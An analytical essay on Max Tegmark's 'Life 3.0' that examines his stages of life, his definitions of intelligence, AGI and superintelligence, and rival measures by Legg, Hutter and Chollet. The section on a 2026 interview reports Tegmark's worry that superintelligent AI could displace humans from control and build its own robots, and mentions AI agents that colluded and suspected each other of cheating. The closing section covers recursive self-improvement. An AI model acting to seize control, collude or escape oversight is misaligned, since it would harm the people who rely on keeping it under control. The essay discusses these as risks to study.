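# Max Tegmark's "Life 3.0": its stages of life and its definitions of intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

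## The book and its three stages of life

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a popular science book by Max Tegmark, a Swedish-born physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Knopf published it in the United States in August 2017. Tegmark trained as a cosmologist but had moved much of his research to AI by then. He is co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety. In a podcast interview that the institute published as Davey's *Transcript* (2017), he said he had written the book for anyone who wanted to join an informed discussion of what happens once machines outdo people at every task. He thought very few scientists talked seriously about that question.

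According to the table of contents in the USI Library's catalogue, the book begins with a short story about a group called the Omega Team and its AI. The first chapter sets out the three stages of life and the main controversies. Tegmark then explains how matter can remember, compute and learn, and discusses the near future of laws, weapons and jobs. Next he covers a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, followed by twelve scenarios for the next 10,000 years, and then the next billion years and beyond. The book ends with chapters on goals and consciousness and an epilogue about the institute.

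Tegmark sorts the experts into three camps by their answers to two questions: when, if ever, AI will surpass humans in every area, and what will follow if it does. He found leading AI researchers in total disagreement on both. Techno-sceptics think that it will never happen or is centuries off, so worrying now is silly. Digital utopians expect it much sooner and welcome it as the natural next step in evolution. The beneficial-AI movement also takes the prospect seriously, but holds that a good outcome depends on starting work early, above all on safety research. *The Great Debate* (2017), a blog post, places Tegmark in this last camp with Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and counts Larry Page of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook as utopians. The labels fit some people loosely. Zuckerberg's remarks in that post, for example, concern medical diagnosis and self-driving cars over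 five to ten years, and have little to do with superintelligence, which in the book means general intelligence far beyond the human level.

### A definition of life without cells or carbon

In *The Third Stage Of Life?*, an excerpt from the book's first chapter, Tegmark defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". School textbook definitions tend to include further conditions, such as being made of cells or containing carbon. Tegmark drops both conditions because they might exclude future intelligent machines and extraterrestrial civilisations. In a 2017 Science Friday radio interview, *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?*, he called the carbon requirement "carbon chauvinism" and said that living things are special because of what they do.

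He argues for this using the example of a bacterium. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it arranges existing atoms in the same pattern as the original and creates no new ones. What replicates is therefore the information that specifies how the atoms are arranged, and nothing in that description requires carbon.

Tegmark openly stipulates this definition. He chose it so as not to exclude machines, so the fact that a machine meets it is not a discovery about machines. The definition is also very broad. sive.rs' *Life 3.0*, a reader's collection of extracts from the book, includes a later passage in which Tegmark says that vortices in turbulent fluids can make copies of themselves, and that clusters of microspheres can cause nearby spheres to form identical clusters. There he reserves the word "life" for an arrangement of particles that can copy itself almost indefinitely by drawing energy and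 raw materials from its environment. This test is stricter than the one-line definition, which matters for some of the borderline cases below.

### Hardware, software and the stages

Tegmark borrows the terms "hardware" and "software" from computing. Hardware is the matter a life form is made of, which is its body or, for a machine, its computer. Software is all the algorithms and knowledge it uses to process information from its senses and decide what to do. A person's software includes the ability to recognise friends, walk, read, calculate and tell jokes. The stages depend on how much of its own hardware and software a life form can design.

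| Stage | Hardware | Software | Example | Arrival on Earth, in Tegmark's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 (biological) | Evolves | Evolves | A bacterium | About 4 billion years ago |
| Life 2.0 (cultural) | Evolves | Designs much of it | A human | About 100,000 years ago |
| Life 3.0 (technological) | Designs | Designs | None yet | Perhaps within the coming century |

Many bacteria have a sensor for the sugar in the liquid around them and swim with whip-like flagella. A simple rule can link the two: if the sugar reading is lower than a couple of seconds ago, reverse the flagella to change direction. The bacterium's DNA fixes the rule, the sensor and the flagella, so the bacterium never learns the rule. In a sense, the species learned over many generations, because all three improved only as natural selection favoured mutations that led to more sugar.

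Humans are born with almost none of the abilities that Tegmark lists as software. His standard example is learning a language. A pupil who picks French over Spanish "installs" one module and not the other, and Tegmark, a native Swedish speaker, told Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, a university podcast, that he had installed an English one. Learning lets Life 2.0 adapt faster than it could by evolving. Bacteria repeatedly exposed to antibiotics may evolve resistance over generations, while a girl who hears that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once. The advantage is greater still for a population, because speech and writing let knowledge pass between people and outlive the person who had it. Tegmark says that human DNA has not changed dramatically in fifty thousand years, while the information in brains, books and computers has exploded.

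Life 3.0 would be able to redesign its own body, as humans can already redesign their knowledge. No living thing today can make itself ten times taller, give itself a brain a thousand times bigger, live for a million years or memorise all of Wikipedia. Life 3.0 would not have these limits. Tegmark expects it to come from AI research, if it arises at all.

### The storage argument

To explain why learning matters so much, Tegmark points out that a person's DNA holds about a gigabyte of information, while the synapses, the connections between neurons, hold about 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times as much. He concludes that no infant could be born speaking perfect English and ready for college entrance exams, because DNA can't store enough information.

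The first figure follows from the size of the human genome, which has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or three quarters of a gigabyte. The second figure is less certain because it assumes one byte for each of about a hundred trillion synapses, and both numbers are rough estimates. But the gap between the two figures is so wide that even a hundredfold error would not close it.

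A genome therefore cannot list the state of every connection in an adult brain, and most of that detail has to come from experience or from the accidents of growth. Tegmark's conclusion about English is stronger than this, and the numbers do not support it, because they measure how much a brain can store rather than how much space English needs. A language model that fits in about a gigabyte can write fluent English. That comparison is only rough, since the genome also has to specify a whole body, but it shows that the brain's total storage does not tell us how much information any one skill needs. DNA also works more like a recipe than a list, and short instructions can produce a lot of detail, as when a program of a few lines fills a disk with the digits of pi. A newborn foal walks within hours, although walking is on Tegmark's list of things that people have to learn. A better explanation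 for why no baby is born speaking English is that languages change over centuries and genes change far more slowly.

The argument also fails to single out humans. A mouse has some 70 million neurons with thousands of synapses each. At one byte per synapse, that is hundreds of gigabytes, while the mouse genome is about as large as ours. Mice would therefore count as Life 2.0 if the test were the gap between what the genome and the synapses can store. Such a gap also doesn't show who or what fills the extra space, since a brain can absorb a hundred terabytes of experience without having designed any of it.

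### Hard cases

Tegmark calls the boundaries between the stages "slightly fuzzy" and gives two intermediate cases. One is the mouse, which he puts at 1.1 because it learns many things but not enough to develop language, and without language most of what it learns dies with it. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018), a review of the book, weights these two reasons differently. It dates Life 2.0 from the first animals able to learn from experience, somewhere between the earliest mammals and the ancestors of humans. On that reading, a mouse is a modest member of Life 2.0, and the second stage is many millions of years old. Tegmark's figure of a hundred thousand years makes sense only if what defines the stage is culture that builds up over generations, as his name for it suggests, although his formal wording, "designs much of its software", does not mention culture.

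His other case is the human with an artificial knee, a pacemaker or a cochlear implant, for which he suggests 2.1. Here he is classifying the species rather than the individual, because humanity designed the pacemaker through its engineers, while most patients could not have designed it themselves. So a species can be at 2.1 even if hardly any of its members has ever designed a piece of hardware.

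The next four cases are not Tegmark's.

A mule, the normally sterile offspring of a horse and a donkey, retains its complexity for decades but never replicates, so on a strict reading of Tegmark's definition it is not alive. Applying the definition to kinds of organism instead of individuals would count the worker bee as alive, because its colony reproduces, but not the mule, because mules do not descend from mules. Tegmark could call the mule alive because its cells replicate, but that would bring cells back into a definition from which he had removed them.

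A virus keeps its structure and multiplies, but only by using the machinery of a cell it infects. The one-line definition of life does not address outside help. If the host counts as part of the environment from which a living thing may draw energy and materials, a virus is Life 1.0. Excluding viruses because they depend on a host would mean excluding AI models too, since they multiply only on computers that other beings build and power.

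Human gene editing moves humanity a little way past 2.1. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Part of their hardware was therefore designed, though not by the girls themselves, and they may pass it on to their children, unlike an artificial knee.

AI models are the hardest case for Tegmark's three stages, which have no place for something designed entirely by others. A model is a large file of numbers that a computer can copy exactly, so it retains its complexity and replicates at least as well as a virus does. Neither its hardware nor its software evolved by natural selection. Engineers designed the chips, and people still largely direct the training. Tegmark distinguishes the stages by "life's ability to design itself", and today's models have little of that ability, so they are not Life 3.0. They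 would be if the stage required only that somebody had designed the hardware and software. They do not fit 1.0 or 2.0 either, because in both of those the hardware evolves.

### What counts as designing

Tegmark's definitions of the three stages depend heavily on the verb "design", which does not mean the same thing throughout. He concedes that family and teachers largely design what a child learns, and that people gain power over their own software only gradually. According to Fourmilab, a child's brain automatically picks up whatever language it hears, whereas an adult has to decide to learn a new one and then work at it. Even the adult mostly chooses and practises, without knowing which synapses will change. An engineer who designs a pacemaker, by contrast, specifies each part and knows what it is for.

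Life 2.0 requires "design" only in the weak sense of having some say over what one learns. Humans would barely count as designing their software by an engineer's standard. Life 3.0 seems to require the strong sense, at least for hardware, because learning can't give anyone a bigger brain. So the step from the second stage to the third is larger than the table suggests, because it extends design to hardware and also requires much more control over the result.

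AI blurs this distinction again. Developers choose a model's training data and objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers. An AI that built its own successor by today's methods would design the chips as an engineer does, but it would train the software, roughly as a teacher trains a student. Calling this Life 3.0 would be fair, but Tegmark's phrase for the third stage, "master of its own destiny", implies rather more control than such a process gives.

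### Impett's objection

Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book for New Left Review, criticizes its use of the terms "hardware" and "software". He argues that the complete separation of the two is a feature of today's computing machinery that Tegmark projects onto living things. Even the names of the stages imitate software version numbers. Impett traces the picture of life as an information-processing system to the cybernetics of the late 1940s, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which grew largely out of American wartime research on radar and weapons. On his account, Tegmark goes beyond an abstract comparison between brains and information processors and treats biological intelligence as formally equivalent to current computer architectures.

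Tegmark's own storage figures illustrate the difficulty. The 100 terabytes of software are stored in synapses, which are physical, so learning French alters brain tissue. Tegmark counts the growth of a child's brain as added hardware and the changes that learning makes to its connections as added software, but in the brain these are not two separate systems. His definition of software also shifts. He first describes life as a system whose software determines both its behaviour and the blueprints for its hardware, which makes DNA part of the software. A few paragraphs later, human software is what people learn after birth, which does not include blueprints for the body.

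The best reply is to treat hardware and software as two descriptions of the same thing rather than as two parts. A synapse is hardware when we describe what it is made of, and software when we describe the information its state carries. This fits Tegmark's view that life copies patterns and not atoms, which he later develops into the claim that computation does not depend on its material. It also keeps the contrast that the stages need, without assuming anything about computer architecture. The girl with the allergy can change her diet the same day because of something she is told, but she cannot become ten times taller that way. The analogy may still be a good one even though it began in weapons research.

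Tegmark admits that the boundaries between his stages are fuzzy, and he uses mice and pacemakers to illustrate differences of degree. This helps less than it seems to, because Impett objects to the two scales on which Tegmark measures those differences. I think the stages still give a rough ordering of forms of life by how much of themselves they can change within a lifetime, and how deliberately. But the talk of installing modules is misleading, because nobody can copy French from one head into another. Each learner has to build it again, slowly, in a different brain, whereas a computer can copy an AI model in full. The vocabulary of Life 2.0 hides this difference, which is one of the largest between people and machines.

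### The "new species" of October 2026

Tegmark returned to the subject of copying nine years later, in an interview with the science populariser Brian Keating, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA covered in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (25 October 2026). He said that superintelligent AI is better regarded as a new species than as a tool, because a species is essentially something that can keep its complexity and copy itself, and AI can certainly copy itself. He added that robots superior to humans in mind and body could clear land and build factories and more robots. He also cited AI agents that had found one another during a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had cooperated, quarrelled and suspected each other of cheating.

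This is almost word for word the 2017 definition of life, now applied to the word "species". The change of label matters somewhat. A bacterium also meets the definition, so meeting it shows only that something is alive in Tegmark's broad sense, not that it is a rival to humans. Such a rival was his worry in the interview, where he asked whether people would remain in charge of the Earth and why they should agree to stop. That worry depends on the word "superintelligent", and copying increases the number of such rivals. The agents' quarrelling is irrelevant to the definition, which has no social condition. In 2017, when a caller to Science Friday likened AI to humanity's offspring, Tegmark called the metaphor beautiful and said that Life 3.0 might be seen as our children, but he also warned that children can turn out badly.

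The new species would become Life 3.0 when its members designed their own successors, including their bodies and chips. Copying itself would not be enough, since Life 1.0 does that too. The robot factories come closer, because the machines there would reproduce their hardware as well as their files, but a factory that builds robots to a fixed plan is not designing them. A superintelligence could presumably design its successors, given the materials and the freedom to use them, so the AI that Tegmark was describing to Keating would very probably be Life 3.0. Present models are not, because people copy, host and largely train them.

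Tegmark's stages of life don't require any particular level of intelligence. A superintelligent system would fall short of Life 3.0 if its owners kept it from altering its own chips, and a population of fairly unintelligent machines would qualify if it kept redesigning its own bodies and programs. Reviewers often overlook this. Johnson (2026), in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, treats superintelligence as the new stage of life, and Fourmilab equates Life 3.0 with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at every cognitive task.

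## Intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals

Tegmark treats intelligence separately from the stages of life. The book's list of terms, as copied on sive.rs, defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals" and artificial intelligence as any non-biological intelligence. In Amara's transcript of his TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark says he kept the definition broad to cover both brains and machines. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) had already quoted a nearly identical definition by Ben Goertzel, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", in *Universal Intelligence*.

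### The definition word by word

"Ability" here means choosing the actions most likely to work, given what one knows, so an intelligent agent can still fail on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and hands over each one if the player answers "yes". An intelligent player soon answers "yes" every time, without knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says it to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say "no" to that note and survive by luck.

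The ability to accomplish goals also depends on more than thinking. Someone who inherits a fortune can accomplish goals they couldn't the day before, without having become more intelligent. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", avoided this problem by defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Tegmark's definition needs the same restriction, and he would probably accept it, since he regards intelligence as a kind of information processing.

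Tegmark says that something has a goal if its behaviour is "more easily explained via its effect than via its cause". It is easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking what would help it win than by tracing the voltages in its chips. The program does not have to want anything, and the goal may really be its user's. The same kind of skill can serve opposite goals. For example, computers also compete in tournaments of "losing chess", where each side tries to lose.

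How easy an explanation is depends on who gives it. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Moravec (1998), describes the reactions when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its builders saw only a database, some scoring functions and raw speed, while Kasparov saw an "alien intelligence". Yet not even the builders could have worked out its moves by hand, so for them too the goal of winning was the more practical explanation. A bigger difficulty is that Tegmark finds goal-oriented behaviour in physics itself. Light follows the quickest path, like a lifeguard who reaches a swimmer sooner by running along the beach before diving in than by taking the straight line. If even light can have a goal, it is mainly the word "complex" that keeps the definition from covering everything.

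Tegmark sets no threshold for complexity. In the video talk *Superintelligence*, he calls intelligence a spectrum of abilities, and any cut-off on a spectrum would be arbitrary. Complexity is also hard to define precisely. Legg and Hutter point out that an extremely complex situation can still be easy if every possible action earns the full reward. They suggest calling a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. But multiplication needs only a short procedure, so by that standard a pocket calculator, which Tegmark counts as narrowly intelligent, might not be accomplishing a complex goal. Chess would be doubtful as well, because a short program could play perfectly by trying every continuation, given vastly more time than is available. A usable measure of difficulty would therefore have to include the time a solution takes as well as its complexity.

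The definition leaves out consciousness, by which Tegmark means subjective experience. In *Substrate-Independence*, an essay for the website Edge, Tegmark (2017) separates the question of why anything feels like something from the question of how intelligence works. A self-driving car can reach the right address whether or not it has experiences. Legg and Hutter take the same view. They accept that an impossibly large table of prepared answers would be intelligent if it performed well enough, an odd consequence that Tegmark's definition shares. Tegmark still considers consciousness important, and writes that a cosmos full of machines without it would be a meaningless waste of space.

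### The athletic quotient

Tegmark thinks it makes no sense to express intelligence as a single number such as an IQ, because there are many goals. He asks his audience to imagine an "Athletic Quotient" whose top scorer would win every gold medal at the Olympics. The scores below, out of ten, are invented to show the problem.

| | Winning at chess | Multiplying long numbers | Learning an unfamiliar game |
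|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculator | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Child | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The ranking depends on how the goals are weighted, which the definition doesn't specify. With equal weights, the child scores highest, averaging 4.3 against 3.3 for each machine. If chess counts for 60 per cent and the other two goals for 20 per cent each, the chess program scores highest, with 6.0 against the child's 3.4.

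Without agreed weights, one system is clearly more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. No two systems in the table can be ranked this way. An older sister who scored 4, 3 and 9 would be more intelligent than the child, but we still could not rank her against the calculator. Adding goals makes such a ranking less likely. If two systems' scores were unrelated and never tied, the chance of one scoring higher on every goal would be one in four for three goals and one in 512 for ten.

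In people, however, different mental abilities are related. Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing and predict academic success well, so a single number for human intelligence is less absurd than the comparison with an athletic quotient suggests. Sport even has something like an athletic quotient in the decathlon, which adds up results from ten events using an agreed scoring table, though nobody expects the winner to beat specialists at the marathon. Tegmark's argument is stronger for machines, because engineers can build one skill without any of the others.

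### Narrow, general and universal intelligence

Narrow intelligence is the ability to accomplish a narrow set of goals, such as playing chess or driving a car. General intelligence is the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. They differ in breadth rather than level, since a calculator has only narrow ability but multiplies far better than the child who uses it. Legg and Hutter give a good test, which is to imagine changing the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

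Universal intelligence is the ability to acquire general intelligence, given access to data and resources. A program might be unable to play chess or hold a conversation, but able to redesign and retrain itself until it could do both. It would be universally intelligent before it was generally intelligent. A newborn baby also seems to meet this definition, given food, company and schooling. But elsewhere the book adds the requirement that a universal intelligence could eventually accomplish any goal as well as any other intelligent entity. A baby would not meet this requirement, because no amount of schooling enables a person to multiply as fast as a computer.

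"General" is ambiguous in a similar way. Tegmark calls human intelligence broad because a child can learn to do almost anything in time, but a four-year-old can do few of those things yet. Legg and Hutter observe that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long we allow for learning.

### Moravec's landscape

Tegmark illustrates how machines gain breadth with Moravec's "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computer performance is a flood that slowly covers the land. It began to cover the lowlands around the middle of the twentieth century and had reached the foothills by the late 1990s. In 1996, for instance, a program called EQP ran for five weeks and proved a conjecture in algebra that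 mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec expected the flood to submerge the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

Moravec explains the shape of the land by saying that people are strong at whatever mattered for survival over a long period and weak at everything else. In Tegmark's version, elevation instead represents difficulty for computers, according to the caption of his drawing quoted in *AI: The Great Flood* (Thompson, 2023). The two maps match only if the things people do best are also the hardest for machines. Tegmark also adds a critical sea level, at which machines become able to design AI and can drive the rise themselves.

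AI has partly followed the order that Moravec's map suggests. By 2026 it could prove difficult new theorems, while robots were still clumsier than people. Conversation fits the map less well, because it is part of social interaction, which is on the peaks, yet language models became fluent at it before robots had matched human dexterity.

The image also fits poorly with Tegmark's rejection of a single score, because a sea has only one level. If AI advanced like that, one number would describe it quite well. The water stands for everything that any machine can do, so a calculator and a chess program flood different places without either becoming more general. Dry land marks the tasks that people still do better, but a single machine may not be able to do all the tasks under water.

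### Substrate independence

Whether machines can match humans at even the hardest tasks depends on whether intelligence needs a brain. Tegmark argues that it doesn't, based on substrate independence, the claim that computation depends on how matter is arranged and not on what the matter is. His favorite comparison is with waves. To calculate how sound fades or echoes, a physicist needs to know its speed in air, but not what air is made of. Some substance must carry the wave, but most details of the substance are irrelevant.

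The argument starts with logic gates, the simple components of computers. A NAND gate takes two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Feeding the same signal into both inputs inverts it, and inverting the output of another NAND gate gives "and". Combining more NAND gates in this way can produce a circuit for any table of inputs and outputs. The gates can be made from transistors, optical circuits or anything else that follows the rule.

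Alan Turing showed that any computer that can perform a certain minimum set of operations can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. A program therefore has no way to detect what kind of machine it is running on. If intelligence is a form of computation, a suitable machine can be intelligent whatever it is made of, and no law of physics limits intelligence to brains.

The premises about gates and universal computers are established engineering and mathematics. The premise that intelligence is computation is open to dispute, but Tegmark's definition makes it easier to defend. Because the definition concerns only what a system can accomplish, a computer would not have to share a brain's inner life to match its intelligence. It would only have to reproduce, closely enough, how the brain turns what it senses into what it does. That could fail if brains relied on a process that no computer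 can simulate, but Legg and Hutter note that standard physics contains no such process.

Speed is a more practical limit. A computer made of water pipes could in principle run the software of a self-driving car, but it would be so slow that the car would crash long before it calculated when to brake. Goals often have deadlines, so the material does affect what a system can accomplish. Tegmark's own example confirms this, since he says that engineers have cut the cost of computing by a factor of a million million million since his grandmothers were born by repeatedly replacing the technology inside computers with something better.

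### Impett's objection about bodies

Tegmark also says that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". Impett replies in New Left Review that universality and disembodiment are unrelated. He writes that no AI researcher would dispute Turing's proof, but many would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter rather than by touching things and interfering with them.

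Impett is logically right. Turing's result implies that a computer could run the program of an educated mind, but it does not show how the computer would acquire that program. A person acquires their program, if we call it that, through years of handling things.

Whether a machine can learn without a body is an empirical question, and the language models of 2026 largely support Tegmark's view that it can. They learn mainly from text and other recordings, yet they write complex software, do original mathematics and explain how to change a tyre, which is far more than the doubters Impett had in mind would have expected. But people with bodies wrote the text, so the models benefit indirectly from what those people learned by touching things. Many models also learn by trial and error, for example by running the code they write and seeing whether it works, which is a way of interfering with the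 world, though only inside computers.

The objection still has force for robots. A language model can direct a robot using general knowledge it learned from reading, but handling objects is harder to learn that way, and developers still rely on demonstrations and on practice in the real world or in simulation. Even with this training, robots are less dependable than people at physical work in unfamiliar places. These limits don't contradict substrate independence, because a robot's body isn't biological either, but they do mean that an internet connection may not be enough for every goal.

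### Legg and Hutter's single scale

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition much like Tegmark's: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn it into a formula that gives the single number Tegmark thinks impossible:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum over all computable environments whose rewards stay within that limit. (Tegmark uses "universal intelligence" for something else,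 the ability to become generally intelligent.)

The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, so an environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favor agents that use Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the machine fails in nearly all others. A crude program that only records which actions have earned rewards scores higher.

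Unlike Tegmark's definition, this measure offers a way to compare a chess program with a child, but the result depends on a particular set of weights. Legg and Hutter admit that measuring program length on a different idealised computer can reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build.

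Tegmark can reply that there are still no neutral weights. His approach ranks one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such an agent also gets a higher total under any positive weights, so Legg and Hutter's approach agrees with every ranking his gives. Legg and Hutter also rank the remaining pairs of agents, but they do so using a convention for the weights that Tegmark need not accept.

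### Chollet's efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, and rejects the assumption that it is a matter of performance. His measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience (the practice or data it has had), and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. He treats skill as only the output of intelligence, because a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or training could be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still fail at anything new.

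Suppose a program reaches a certain standard at a new board game after a million practice games, and a child reaches the same standard after fifty. Tegmark would score them equally at that game. Chollet would rate the child far higher, unless the child started with much more relevant knowledge.

Part of the answer is already in the book, because Tegmark includes learning in general intelligence. Reaching a good standard within fifty games is a complex goal, which the child accomplishes and the program does not. In his video talk, Tegmark calls machine learning "very unimpressive" beside human learning, since a machine might need tens of thousands of pictures to tell cats from dogs, while a child can sometimes learn what a cat is from one. His concept of universal intelligence is even closer to Chollet's view. It resembles an old definition by the psychologist H. Woodrow, "the capacity to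 acquire capacity", which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) praises for moving attention from the results of training to its efficiency.

Tegmark and Chollet still disagree about narrow intelligence. Tegmark counts a chess program as intelligent even if it never learns anything, whereas for Chollet its skill might reflect only the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet's view better explains why a calculator seems unintelligent, but it is less convincing as a complete account. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Efficient learning is also difficult to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use abstract puzzles, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general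 intelligence.

The better definition depends on the question. A researcher trying to build a better learner has good reason to prefer Chollet's. "Life 3.0" is about what will happen to people once machines can outdo them, and for that question the amount of training the machines needed matters less. A machine that became the world's best engineer would be just as capable if it had taken a billion practice runs to get there.

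## Where AGI and superintelligence begin

The book defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the "ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans", according to the list of terms copied on sive.rs, and uses "human-level AI" and "strong AI" as synonyms. It defines superintelligence as "general intelligence far beyond human level". Tegmark used looser definitions in the video talk *Superintelligence*, where AGI is a machine "better than us at all goals" and a superintelligence is "way better" at them.

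### From "any cognitive task" to "all goals"

The word "cognitive" leaves out physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Working out where the owner keeps the filters is a cognitive task, but pouring the water is physical. A machine without hands could therefore be AGI by the book's definition, though not by the talk's. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI once covered physical jobs such as fixing a car, but that most of the field narrowed the term when robotics lagged behind computing.

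"All goals" also includes human goals for which a machine is ineligible, however intelligent it is, such as winning Olympic medals, holding public office and bearing children.

Replacing "at least as well" with "better" makes the condition impossible to meet. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw when neither player makes a mistake, so no machine can beat a person who plays it perfectly. Nor can a machine beat a careful adult at adding two and two, unless speed is part of the goal. Tegmark presumably meant "better wherever there is room to be better". The book's wording avoids both problems.

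### Which humans?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a phrase like "human-level" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions.

If "humans" means a typical person, the standard is easy to meet on most specialised tasks, because a typical person can't read an X-ray or speak Finnish. A stricter standard is the typical practitioner, such as an ordinary radiologist, and the strictest is the best person at each task. Nobody has ever been the world's best chess player, tax lawyer and translator of Finnish poetry at once, so an AGI that met the strictest standard would already exceed every individual who has ever lived.

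Tegmark's definition doesn't specify which of these standards applies, and usage has drifted towards the strictest. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that many people who now talk about AGI mean what he would call superintelligence. In the same article, Musser also distinguishes breadth of ability from level of ability, and counts the first large language models as general although they could barely write. On that view, AGI arrived years ago. Tegmark's definition is stricter because it requires human-level ability as well as breadth.

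### One failure, or no proof

Taken literally, "any cognitive task" means every cognitive task, so a machine is not AGI if people reliably do better at even one. Passing a finite set of tests can't show that a machine is AGI, because people can always think of another task.

A random sample would support a weaker conclusion. If a machine matched people on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a pool, we could be 95 per cent confident that it falls short on fewer than about three in a thousand of the tasks in that pool. In a pool of a million tasks, the machine could still fall short on nearly 3,000. There is also no list of all cognitive tasks to draw from.

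Success on some tasks predicts success on others only to the extent that abilities are correlated. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean this correlation, not the number of abilities. Krakauer found that language models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. On one set of four benchmarks, a single factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent once models specialised in reasoning arrived. The second figure comes from just four models. If it holds up, a good score in one area now predicts scores in other areas less well than it did.

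One practical remedy, proposed in *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, is a judge who can set any task without revealing it beforehand, so that developers can't prepare for it. Another is to require success at only some tasks. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

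Tegmark uses the weaker wording "virtually any" goal in his definition of general intelligence, and his definition of superintelligence builds on that. Read strictly, his definitions allow a machine to be superintelligent without being AGI, if people are still better than it at one obscure cognitive task. He surely didn't intend this, and adding "virtually" to the definition of AGI would fix it.

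### How far is "far beyond"?

Tegmark gives no figure for the margin. In the talk, he says machines might one day be as much smarter than us as we are than snails, but this is an illustration, not a minimum.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Greatly" is no more exact than "far". The rest of the definition is more helpful, because "domains of interest" excludes trivial ones such as noughts and crosses, and "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. His 1998 definition also specifies which humans to compare with, requiring an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

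Some fields have a scale for measuring gaps in ability. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's can expect to score about 91 per cent of the available game points. But no common scale covers chess, physics and friendship, so whether general intelligence is "far beyond" human level remains a matter of judgement.

Speed makes that judgement harder. A machine that thought just like a good engineer, only a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Bostrom counts such a machine as one kind of superintelligence. Tegmark's definition probably includes it too, since many goals have deadlines. He also estimates that the laws of physics allow computers 10³³ times as powerful as those of 2017. Even if power doubled every couple of years, reaching that limit would take over two centuries.

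### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good linked the two thresholds in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. "Life 3.0" defines that term as recursive self-improvement that rapidly leads to superintelligence.

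Good's starting point was already a superintelligence in Tegmark's sense. Tegmark requires only machines that are better than people at what he calls the "narrow task" of building AI. Machines might reach that point before they were AGI. An AGI that merely matched a typical person might not reach it, since a typical person can't do AI research. Reaching AGI guarantees only on the stricter readings of "humans" that the process can start.

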